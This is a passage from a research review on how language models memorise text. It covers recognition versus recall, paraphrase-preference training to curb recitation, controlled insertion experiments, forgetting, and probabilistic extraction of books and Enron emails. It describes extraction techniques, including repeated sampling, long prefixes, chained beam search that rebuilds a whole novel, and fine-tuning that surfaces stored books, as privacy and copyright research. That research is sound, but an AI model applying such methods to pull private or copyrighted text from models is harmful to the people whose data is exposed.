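One possible reason is that R1's thinking gives it several attempts. It can draft a line and redraft it if it lacks a word from the hint, or write out the preceding lines as an additional cue. Generation-recognition theory would predict a benefit from this, since the model could reject a wrong candidate that it would otherwise have given as its answer. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh did not analyse the thinking, so this explanation is a guess. They treat the pair as their closest comparison of two kinds of post-training,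 but point out that it does not isolate any one component. DeepSeek also released the two models almost a year apart and changed more than the post-training in that time.

### Training a model to recite less

In these comparisons, any loss of recitation was a side effect of post-training. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, set out to produce it deliberately, because developers may not want a model to copy its training data into a story or an essay. Their method, Paraphrase Preference Optimization, starts by finding text that the model has memorised. They took a million web documents, gave the model the first 64 tokens of each and compared the next 32 tokens of its output with the original. They kept the 16,000 closest matches and had a larger model paraphrase every passage. Then they trained the model to prefer the paraphrase to the original by minimising this quantity:

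loss = −log σ( β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] − β log [π(x) / π₀(x)] )

Here x is the memorised passage and y its paraphrase. π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a text, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training. σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly a difference affects the training. The loss falls when the paraphrase becomes more probable relative to the original than it was in the frozen copy.

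After this training, the base model Llama 3.1 8B could continue 1.6% of book passages, down from 15.6%, although the training set contained only web text. When Chen and colleagues trained it on randomly chosen passages instead of memorised ones, the share fell only to 12.6%. The model had apparently learned something general about text it had memorised, not just to avoid 16,000 particular passages. In web documents outside the training set, the passages that lost the most probability were also ones to which the model had previously assigned very high probability.

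The more informative results are for Tulu 3 8B, an instruction-tuned model built on the same Llama base. Chen and colleagues measured two kinds of recall. In the continuation tests, they gave the model the start of a passage (200 tokens for books, 64 for web pages) and had it continue the text. In the request test, they asked for a poem by title or for the first 100 words of a book. An answer counted as a success if it shared more than half of the reference wording in the right order, with gaps allowed. The table gives the percentage of successes.

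| Version of the model | Continues book passages | Continues web passages | Recites on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 16.0 | 33.4 | 26.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after ordinary instruction tuning | 1.2 | 19.9 | 28.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B with ParaPO | 0.0 | 15.7 | 5.5 |
| Switchable ParaPO, copying allowed | 0.4 | 16.1 | 27.5 |
| Switchable ParaPO, copying discouraged | 0.6 | 7.6 | 10.5 |

Ordinary instruction tuning, with no special measures against copying, nearly stopped the model from continuing book passages but did not reduce its recitation on request. If the tuning had generally erased memorised text or taught the model to refuse to recite it, both scores should have dropped.

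The comparison has two weaknesses. The request test uses the openings of public-domain books and poems, which are probably better known than passages from the middle of a book. Also, a base model has not been trained to answer requests, so 26.5% may understate how much it could recite. The tuned model's greater tendency to follow requests could therefore mask some real loss of memorised text.

The last two rows describe a single model under two settings. During training, Chen and colleagues put a line reading "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" in its instructions, and reversed the preference when copying was allowed. With the same parameters, the model recited 27.5% of the works on request under "Copying: Yes" and 10.5% under "Copying: No". The lower recall therefore cannot mean that the model had lost the works. But permission to copy did not restore the model's ability to continue book passages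 after instruction tuning. The rate stayed at 0.4%, far below the base model's 16.0%.

Chen and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorise more. Without the switch, the method also had unwanted effects, reducing the base model's recitation on request from 26.5% to 1.5% and slightly lowering its scores in general knowledge and mathematics.

### Not stored, declined or no longer continued

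A model may fail to recite a line because it has not memorised it, because it has memorised the line but refuses to output it, or because post-training has changed how it responds to an unfinished line. In the last case, it may answer, explain or compose where the base model would have continued the line. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a property of the model, from extraction, which is a property of its output. A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

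A refusal to recite a text is easiest to spot when it is explicit. In July 2023, ChatGPT refused D'Souza and Mimno's request for Sylvia Plath's "Daddy", citing copyright, but recited the poem the same day in response to the same request. The refusal therefore did not show whether the poem was stored. The switchable version of ParaPO shows that a model can also withhold memorised text without saying so, by producing other words, and only a change of instructions then reveals this.

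Researchers can train a model a little further on something else to find out whether it lacks a text or has memorised it but cannot reproduce it because of post-training. Ma and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it 500 tokens from a book and compared the next 30 tokens of output with the original, repeating this throughout each of nine books. The base version did well on five of them and typically continued *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* perfectly. The instruction-tuned version, which received the text in a chat format, did badly on all nine.

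Ma and colleagues then trained the instruction-tuned version on 500 or 1,000 passages from 43 other books, each split into a beginning and its continuation. Its scores on the five books rose noticeably, and on *Alice* it came close to the base version. The training passages could not have taught it *Alice*, so the text must already have been in its parameters. The other four books did not recover. Two had joined Project Gutenberg after the model's training data ended, and the other two are obscure books that hardly anyone has rated, so the model had probably never learned any of them.

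*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports the same contrast between the base and instruction-tuned versions of the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It also reports that further training led other models to produce book text. Cooper agrees that such training can reveal stored text but rejects the paper's headline figures, which count matches of only five words. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a good model will produce many short matches by chance. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, which may have supplied some of the wording.

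Cooper's objection is weaker for the sonnets, even though an eight-word line is well short of 50 tokens. The model gets one attempt at one particular line, whereas *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* compared 100 outputs for every excerpt with the entire book. Coincidence cannot explain 337 correct lines out of 350.

These distinctions rule out some explanations for the Hafez results but do not settle on one. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the DeepSeek models can continue Shakespeare when given nearly the same prompt, so post-training has not stopped them from continuing verse in general. It may still have stopped them from recalling weakly memorised lines without affecting famous ones. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh could look for this effect in Gemma 2 9B by checking whether the sonnet lines it could still recall after instruction tuning were the best-known ones.

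With open models, researchers can directly compute the probability of the true next line in both the base and tuned versions, after either the preceding line alone or a request for the next one. A line that was never stored should be improbable in all four cases, and no more probable than a newly written line of similar quality. If post-training has changed how the model treats unfinished text, the line should be probable in the base version and much less so in the tuned one, at least after the preceding line alone. If the tuned model is refusing to recite the line, the line's probability should recover when the instructions permit recitation or when the researcher supplies the first word or two.

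Outsiders cannot run the full comparison on GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 because their base versions are not public. But they could ask for the whole ghazal, identifying it by its opening verse, and check whether the missing verse appears in the right place. ChatGPT produced 72 poems when asked for them and 26 when given the first line alone, which suggests that the form of the question can make a large difference.

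## Sentences seen a known number of times: recognition comes before recall

Researchers can control how often a model sees a text by training it a set number of times on texts it has not seen before. In such experiments, models have recognised texts after fewer exposures than they needed to recall them. The number of exposures needed varies greatly with the training method.

### One, two or three exposures

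In an early experiment, Orhan (2023, *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*) tested 19 pretrained models that are small by current standards, with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. The experiment used 6,007 sentences from 2022 blog posts, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. Orhan trained each model on 600 of these sentences, showing it each sentence one, two or three times, and then tested it.

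In each trial of the recognition test, Orhan paired a studied sentence with a distractor that the model had not seen. A trial counted as correct if the model gave the studied sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. In the recall test, the model received the first half of a studied sentence and continued it by greedy decoding. The score was the length of the longest match with the original, as a share of the whole sentence. The supplied half counted towards the match, so a score of about 0.5 meant no recall and a score of 1 meant complete recall.

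After one exposure, almost all the models had very high recognition scores, but none came near perfect recall. After two exposures, the best models recalled ordinary sentences very well, and after three, most models recalled them almost perfectly.

Orhan also tested harder distractors, first paraphrases of the studied sentences and then copies with one word replaced by a synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". Recognition accuracy fell only slightly and stayed very high, so the models had learned the exact wording and not just the gist.

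The kind of material made more difference to recall. Orhan also trained the models on lists of 25 random words from *Moby-Dick* and on strings of scrambled letters. Models could tell a studied list from an unstudied one after one exposure, but their recall of lists and strings was still close to the minimum after two. After three, only the best models recalled them well.

After one exposure, the model even gave studied word lists a higher probability than ordinary sentences it had not seen. This is weaker evidence of memory than it seems, because training had also made ordinary sentences less probable and had partly taught the model to expect lists of random words, whichever words they contained. Comparing a studied random list with an unstudied one avoids this problem.

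A few sentences were recalled perfectly after one exposure. In a BLOOM model with 7 billion parameters, these sentences were shorter on average than the rest, as would be expected if the probability of recalling a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. They had been no more predictable than the others before training.

### The same comparison during pretraining

Orhan searched for the learning rates and batch sizes that gave the best memory, and each model's study set was only 600 sentences. Pretraining is far less favourable to memory. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, with book passages, invented biographies, exam questions and other material inserted. They randomly assigned each inserted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed web documents that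 matched the inserted texts to keep the counts accurate.

The table shows how often a model trained on 500 billion tokens gave an inserted text a higher probability per token than an unseen text of the same kind. This is the same comparison as Orhan's, and random guessing would also score 50% here.

| Copies inserted | Book passages, 8 billion parameters | Biographies, 8 billion | Exam questions, 8 billion | Book passages, 1 billion | Biographies, 1 billion |
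|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 53% | 52% | 51% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% | 63% | 50% | 56% |
| 16 | 73% | 90% | 86% | 55% | 70% |
| 64 | over 99% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 93% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% | over 99% | 100% |

A matching model that had seen none of the inserted texts scored between 49% and 55% on the book passages, so the 54% score after one copy is hardly evidence of memory.

To test recall, Wei and colleagues gave models the first 50 tokens of a passage and required them to reproduce the next 100 exactly. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave Wikipedia passages a measurably higher probability after 4 copies, but began to reproduce them only at 16. At 4 copies, models also began to assign a higher probability to the inserted version of a sentence than to a paraphrase of it. Recognition came before recall, as in Orhan's experiment, although both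 needed many more exposures.

The difference in numbers probably comes from how the models were trained. Each parameter update in the Hubble models uses about two million tokens, so a passage shares its update with much other text, and billions more tokens follow. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of texts, gives results closer to Orhan's. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Qwen model, given the preceding text, could supply over 94% of phone numbers that had occurred five times.

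The number of copies a model needs to memorise text in pretraining is not fixed either. Wei and colleagues found that, with the same number of copies, memory was weaker in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion, and stronger in larger models. The training task also matters. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares a model trained to continue text with one trained to fill gaps in it. The gap-filling model recalled little after a few repetitions but recalled more than the other model after many.

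### What one exposure leaves behind

A score near 50% after one copy could mean that the model retained nothing, or that the test was too crude to detect what it retained. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, distinguished between these possibilities using OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They reran its mid-training, a final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining, and replaced about 0.135% of the text with documents of their own. They chose these at random, one from each of 7,814 pairs of documents with similar length, source and difficulty. For comparison, they used the institute's own run, which did not include these documents but otherwise used the same data in the same order.

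One exposure raised the log-probability of a new document by 0.022 per token more than that of its partner, which makes each token about 2% more probable. Ranking documents by the model's probabilities alone put an inserted document above an uninserted one only 52% of the time, because documents differ so much in how predictable they are. Subtracting the twin's log-probabilities raised the figure to 77%.

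The comparison with partners was essential because training on similar texts can make a text familiar to a model. Papers from the research archive arXiv that Banaei and colleagues had held back also gained 0.042 per token, since the model had trained on many papers like them. That is more than the 0.023 that an arXiv paper gained from its own insertion.

For arXiv papers, the gain from insertion grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 per token for one copy to 0.159 for eight and 0.726 for 32. At eight copies, Banaei and colleagues could use the twin to identify 79% of the inserted papers while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, though they tested this on only about 100 pairs.

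They did not test recall, but a rough calculation shows how unlikely it would be. Suppose a model gives each token of an unseen 50-token passage a probability of 0.1, so the whole passage has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. A gain of 0.726 per token multiplies this by e^(50 × 0.726), or about 6 × 10¹⁵, which raises it to only about 6 × 10⁻³⁵. Real gains are uneven across tokens, so some passages will be much more probable than this. But a gain large enough to identify most documents can still be too small for exact recall.

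This is how the psychologists' single-strength account would work in a language model. One quantity, the gain in log-probability, grows with exposure and passes the recognition threshold long before the recall threshold. That is enough to explain why recognition came first in Orhan's experiment and with the Hubble passages.

### When the cue or the wording changes

The results for the Hubble biographies are harder to explain with a single memory strength. Each biography gives an invented person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a random identifier like those software uses to label records. In the recognition test, Wei and colleagues put each of 10 candidate answers (15 for email addresses) into the sentence and took the one with the highest probability as the model's choice. In the recall test, the model had to write the answer itself.

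With the rest of the biography as a cue, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens chose correctly almost every time when its training data included 16 copies. Recall was less successful than choice from the same cue, and both dropped sharply when the cue was only the person's name. Some correct answers didn't require memory, since even models not trained on the biographies could often guess a nationality from a name.

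Nobody can guess a random identifier, but the Hubble models could pick the right one from the candidates and could write it out when given the whole biography up to that point. Given only the name, they wrote a generic statement. The identifier had appeared in training equally often in each case, so the cue must have caused the failure. This fits Tulving's later view of human memory, in which success depends on the trace and the cue together, better than the view that success depends only on how strongly the identifier is stored.

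When the cue was only the name and nationality, recall also tended to be less successful for facts that came later in the biography, except for email addresses and identifiers. A model that has learned a biography as a sequence may need the middle to recall the end, much as Rubin's students recited verse with each piece of wording bringing up the next.

Wei and colleagues then trained another model on reworded biographies, using a new paraphrase for every copy. Given the full original text around the gap, it chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. Given only the name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better than its exact-copy counterpart when the number of copies was high. Varied wording had made the facts easier to reach from a new cue but slightly harder to identify in the original sentence. A single memory strength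 cannot explain both effects, but two strengths, one for the fact and one for its wording, might. The benefit depended on model size, since the 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not produce the facts at all.

Exposure to test items can even lower accuracy when the test uses a different format. Wei and colleagues inserted items from WinoGrande, a test in which one of two candidates must fill the gap in a sentence. In the training data, some items appeared as multiple-choice questions followed by the correct answer. In the test, the researchers instead filled the gap with each candidate and compared the probabilities of the two sentences. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose, although a stronger memory for the answer should have raised it.

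### Forgetting under further training

Orhan also measured how recall declines with further training, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. He exposed the model to the study sentences three times, then continued training it on news articles. Recall of ordinary sentences dropped steeply within about ten parameter updates, then declined slowly. After 100,000 updates it was still above the floor, and the model recalled some sentences almost perfectly. Recall of random words and strings was at the floor after about ten updates.

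Recognition lasted much better than recall. The model could still tell studied word lists from new ones when it could no longer recall the studied ones, as expected if recognition has the lower threshold. But it lost much of its ability to tell random lists and strings from ordinary sentences. This drop is partly due to using ordinary sentences as distractors, since the news articles had made them more probable again.

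Further training can erase recognition too. Wei and colleagues trained several 1-billion-parameter models, inserting the texts during only one part of pretraining. When the insertions were all in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memory of them. Even for texts inserted 256 times, both the probability of the wording and the preference for the inserted paraphrase declined once the insertions stopped. Insertions in the last quarter left more memory than the same number spread over the whole run.

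Banaei and colleagues tracked the trace of one exposure through 24 saved versions of their model. It kept 68% of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. This fading can't be seen from the finished model alone, where documents inserted early and late were about equally detectable. Early documents left a stronger trace, because the learning rate falls over the run, but it had more time to fade.

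They also put both models through the official post-training, and 89% of the average gain remained. This fits the evidence from the sonnets that a tuned model can stop reciting text still stored in its parameters, though one exposure leaves a far weaker trace than a famous poem does.

The number of times a model has seen a passage is, by itself, a poor predictor of how long the model will remember it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that training on other text tends to overwrite memorised passages that have many copies, so the model needs to see further copies to restore them. On average, other training hardly affected memorised passages without duplicates.

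### Asking the model outright

In most of these recognition tests, the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to different texts. A multiple-choice question about a verse of Hafez is a different task, because the model has to read the options, follow the instructions and answer with a letter. It could answer wrongly even if it assigns the right verse the highest probability, or find the right answer by reasoning when another verse is more probable.

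Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested recognition with direct questions. They taught 150 invented facts to eight open models with between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, using ten paraphrases of each fact. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They tested recall by asking what cures the disease, and recognition by asking whether a named cure was the right one. The recognition score averaged accuracy on true and false cures, so a model that always said yes would score only 50%.

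In all eight models, recognition developed before recall. At some points it was well above chance while recall was near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, still had a gap throughout. When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The original training sentences also became less probable as recall collapsed, but this drop did not predict how much recognition declined. Answering a question about a fact evidently depends on more than the probability of the training sentences that stated it.

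The researchers looked for the same pattern in commercial models. They could not control how often these models had seen a fact, so they compared facts with more and less coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, an average of 84%, or 68% after correction for guessing. The correction reduces the gap between recognition and recall from 34 points to 18. More thinking did not meaningfully improve recall.

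Recall and recognition differed most clearly when Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version. The models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one, but they accepted both when asked about each. Recall and recognition could still both depend on a single strength for each answer if the answers compete in recall. The new answer would then only have to be stronger than the old one to be recalled every time, while a yes-or-no question tests each answer separately.

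*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports on facts that a model had learned from repeated statements and could no longer produce after learning others. Statements of these facts had kept about 69% of the log-probability they gained when the model first learned them, and most of the wrong answers gave the newest fact. The old facts had lost some strength, but much of the failure seems to come from competition from newer facts.

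A general tendency to say yes could also make a model accept an outdated answer. Davidson and colleagues tested for something similar in GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3, using the weekly Billboard song chart. The models wrongly accepted a song more often if it had held the same chart position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. A habit of agreeing would have affected both equally, but a song from a neighbouring week is also a better guess.

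## Book passages sampled many times: memorisation measured as a probability

The completion scores for Hafez and the sonnets come from one answer per prompt, so they don't show how close a model came to writing the right text. Researchers who study memorised emails and books therefore now measure the probability that a model will reproduce a passage. Some passages that greedy decoding never produces appear in about one in six samples. Others are too improbable to appear in any practical number of samples, but are still far more probable than comparable new text.

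### One attempt by greedy decoding

The older completion test, which gives a yes-or-no result, comes from privacy research, where the worry is that a model might reveal a phone number or a private message from its training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) split passages of training text into a prefix, which they gave to the model, and a 50-token suffix. A passage counted as extractable if greedy decoding from the prefix reproduced the suffix exactly.

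Carlini and colleagues ran the test mainly on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on an 825-gigabyte text collection called the Pile. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the test passages after a prefix of 50 tokens and 65% after a prefix of 450. The researchers deliberately included many passages that occur dozens or hundreds of times in the Pile, so these figures don't represent the memorised share of the whole collection, which they put at 1% or more.

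Some suffixes are easy to predict without memory, so GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different web text, was tested on the same prompts. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of its successes must have come from memory.

Carlini and colleagues called the effect of prefix length the discoverability phenomenon. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so a longer prefix can only reveal memorised text that a shorter one did not elicit. Failure to reproduce a passage after a 50-token prefix is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it.

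The rest of the prompt also has more influence when the prefix is short. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) compares prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens in three models, with and without other text before the prefix. With a short prefix, that text could shift the probabilities noticeably. Longer prefixes made the true suffix more probable and reduced this effect. The first verse of a couplet by Hafez is probably shorter than any of these prefixes, so the instructions around it could easily affect whether a model continues it.

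### Counting the attempts

Carlini and colleagues also tried beam search, a decoding method that follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. It extracted only slightly more text, and they concluded that the choice of decoding method made little difference. But Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues found in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) that repeated sampling makes a large difference.

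Suppose one sampled attempt reproduces a passage with probability q. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the chance that the model reproduces it at least once in n attempts is at least p. If the chance of success on a single attempt, q, is 1%, then 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and 300 give a 95% chance. The passage is then extractable for n = 300 and p = 0.95, but not for n = 100 and p = 0.95. The older test is the special case with greedy decoding, n = 1 and p = 1.

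Researchers can calculate q without drawing samples. They give the model the whole passage once, read off the probability it assigns to each true token of the suffix, and multiply these probabilities. Hayes and colleagues checked this method against 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results agreed. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, so most of this research uses open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters.

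One of their examples shows how a single token can make greedy decoding miss a memorised passage. Pythia 12B, another open model trained on the Pile, ranked the true token first at each of the first 36 positions of a 50-token suffix, but second at the 37th. Greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token there and produced a different ending. Given the true text up to each later position, the model again ranked the true token first. With sampling, it reproduced the entire suffix in 16.2% of attempts. The true suffix was also more probable as a whole than the text greedy decoding produced. This can happen because choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't guarantee the most probable sequence.

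Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile. They used top-k sampling with k = 40, which draws each token from the 40 most probable ones. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling could extract 9.04% given unlimited attempts. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The sampling figures include emails that would take a very long time to appear.

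Greedy decoding can also overstate what a user is likely to see. It reproduces any passage in which every true token ranks first, even if each is only slightly more probable than the alternatives. If all 50 tokens of a suffix have a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding succeeds every time, but a sampled attempt succeeds only about 0.5% of the time. On the Enron emails, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 sampled attempts per email before the share of emails with at least a 50% chance of appearing at least once matched the share reproduced by greedy decoding.

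Greedy decoding and sampling can rank models differently by how much they have memorised. Greedy decoding extracted more emails from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo 1.3B for every number of attempts.

A model might produce almost any text if sampled often enough, so Hayes and colleagues also tested emails from a spam collection that was not in the training data. Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of reproducing an email within 500,000 samples for 0.3% of the spam emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. Luck and predictability therefore account for little of the result, though the two collections may differ in how predictable their emails are.

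### How one memory can fail one test and pass another

The same arithmetic can produce a gap between recall and recognition. Suppose a verse has 12 tokens. Given the correct preceding text, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of 11 tokens and 0.2 to the remaining one. At that remaining position, it assigns 0.5 to an incorrect token.

Greedy decoding always fails on this verse, because it takes the rival every time. The probability that one sampled attempt succeeds is:

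q = 0.6¹¹ × 0.2 ≈ 0.00073

The model recalls the verse about once in 1,378 attempts. A tester would need about 3,170 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. A benchmark that takes a single answer will almost certainly score the model as unable to recall the verse.

Now suppose a researcher compares the verse with a distractor whose tokens have an average probability of 0.05 (a geometric mean, since the probabilities multiply). The whole distractor has a probability of 0.05¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the true verse is about 3 trillion times more probable. The true verse would be more probable than any distractor of the same length that averages less than about 0.55 per token. The model fails the recall test and easily passes the recognition test, although both results come from the same probabilities.

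Some of the Hafez verses that models can pick out but not write may be cases of this kind. But the example doesn't show that an assistant makes this comparison when it answers a multiple-choice question with a letter.

The example also shows that the effect of a hint can depend heavily on the decoding method. If the prompt supplied the one difficult token in its place and nothing else changed, greedy decoding would go from never completing the verse to always completing it. The chance that a sampled attempt completes the verse would rise only fivefold, to about one in 276. A small amount of help can therefore cause a large jump in a greedy completion score.

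### Books in open-weight models

A novel is long enough to show how these probabilities vary within one work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured them for 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They were interested in copyright, which protects particular works, so an average over a whole training set was of little use to them.

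The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and others had used for training. Cooper and colleagues picked 100 at random and chose the other 100 deliberately, including popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. The 200 books are therefore not a representative sample of Books3.

The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 windows. They split each window into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, then computed the probability that the model would continue the prefix with the exact suffix under top-k sampling. They counted a suffix as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding standard for 50 tokens because it requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

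They then calculated coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix. The table shows how coverage changes with the required probability for the first Harry Potter novel and for *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Probability of 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
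| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Coverage is generous in one respect, because the windows overlap so much that each character has roughly twenty chances to fall inside an extracted suffix. Each prefix also contains 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage doesn't mean that a model will recite the book from its title alone.

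Most of the books had less than 2% coverage in both Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 but had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, so the average is a poor guide to how much of an individual book a model has memorised.

Models of similar size also differed greatly on the same book. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B. Newer Llamas usually memorised more than older ones of similar size, although Meta had trained them all on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data didn't guarantee that a model would memorise it. The number of copies may explain part of the difference, since popular books and quotations from them occur in many other places, but Cooper and colleagues couldn't count the copies.

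Longer prefixes again revealed more memorised text. When the prefix grew from 50 to 800 tokens, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. This comparison used the same book throughout, whereas Carlini and colleagues had drawn separate passages for each prefix length, so differences between the passages could have contributed to their result. The gains became smaller as the prefixes grew, and parts of some books could not be extracted even at 800 tokens.

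Cooper and colleagues used two controls to check that they were measuring memorisation. For the first, they used Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only suffixes they could extract from it for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. For the second, they tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. In one of these books, a novel, no suffix reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. This is far below the threshold of 10⁻³.

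Cooper and colleagues also tried to recover *Harry Potter* as continuous text. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter, generated 50 tokens at a time by beam search, and fed the output back as the next prompt. They intervened only to insert a chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter. The result matched the book almost word for word, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Each stretch of recalled text served as the cue for the next, as in Rubin's account of how people recite verse. Cooper and colleagues describe this as an extreme case, not typical of the other books they tested.

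### Near matches and apparent jumps

All these figures are for exact matches. A follow-up study, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), also counted continuations within five token edits of the true 50-token suffix. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% probability of producing the exact suffix and at least a 71.6% probability of producing a near match. The greedy continuation was a near match, so the older test would have recorded a failure even though the model usually gets the passage almost right.

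Adding up the probabilities of all the near matches is difficult because there are so many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a 50-token suffix by at most two substitutions. Most are nonsense with practically no probability. Cooper and colleagues used a form of beam search to collect up to 800 of the most probable continuations, then added up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. The total is a lower bound, and computing it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

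The table shows the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B that were extracted under each of four scoring rules.

| | Greedy decoding | Probability of 0.1% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Within five token edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The model and the passages are the same in all four cells, but the highest rate is more than four times the lowest. Rates stayed near zero for Wikipedia text written after the training data ended, so chance matches alone don't explain the higher rates under the looser rules.

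In Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* counted as extracted only when near matches were allowed. For 1,289 of them, top-k sampling could not have produced the exact text. Many of the differences were trivial. In one passage, the model put a space after a dash where the reference text had none, and the near matches had a combined probability of 77.7%. Cooper and colleagues suggest that some variants come from training on several editions.

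Exact match has another effect, which is to make gradual improvement look sudden. If every token of a passage has the same probability, the chance of reproducing the whole passage changes like this:

| Probability per token | 12-token verse | 50-token passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 28% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 54% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 89% | 61% |

A modest increase in per-token probability, from 0.90 to 0.99, takes the verse from mostly wrong to mostly right and raises the chance of reproducing the 50-token passage more than a hundredfold. If a researcher tested only a few models or exposure counts, the passage could seem to go from absent to memorised in one step. This arithmetic fits the controlled experiments, in which passages became measurably more probable after fewer copies than models needed to reproduce them.

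Greedy decoding makes the change even sharper. If the true token's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51 against a single rival, and all the other true tokens already rank first, the model goes from never reproducing the passage to always reproducing it. The result for a single verse can only be right or wrong, but an average over thousands of passages changes more gradually because they cross the threshold at different times.

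Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the general argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), showing that many abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger improve gradually under a scoring rule that gives partial credit. The jump in complete recitations is still real, since someone who wants the whole verse will get it far more often at a per-token probability of 0.99 than at 0.90. But the jump doesn't imply that the memory behind it changed just as abruptly.

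### When a threshold is needed

Some purposes need a yes-or-no answer. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless to a thief, so exact match is the right test for phone numbers. A developer must decide whether to release a model, and a court must decide whether a company has copied a work. Probabilities can inform these decisions, but someone still has to set a threshold.

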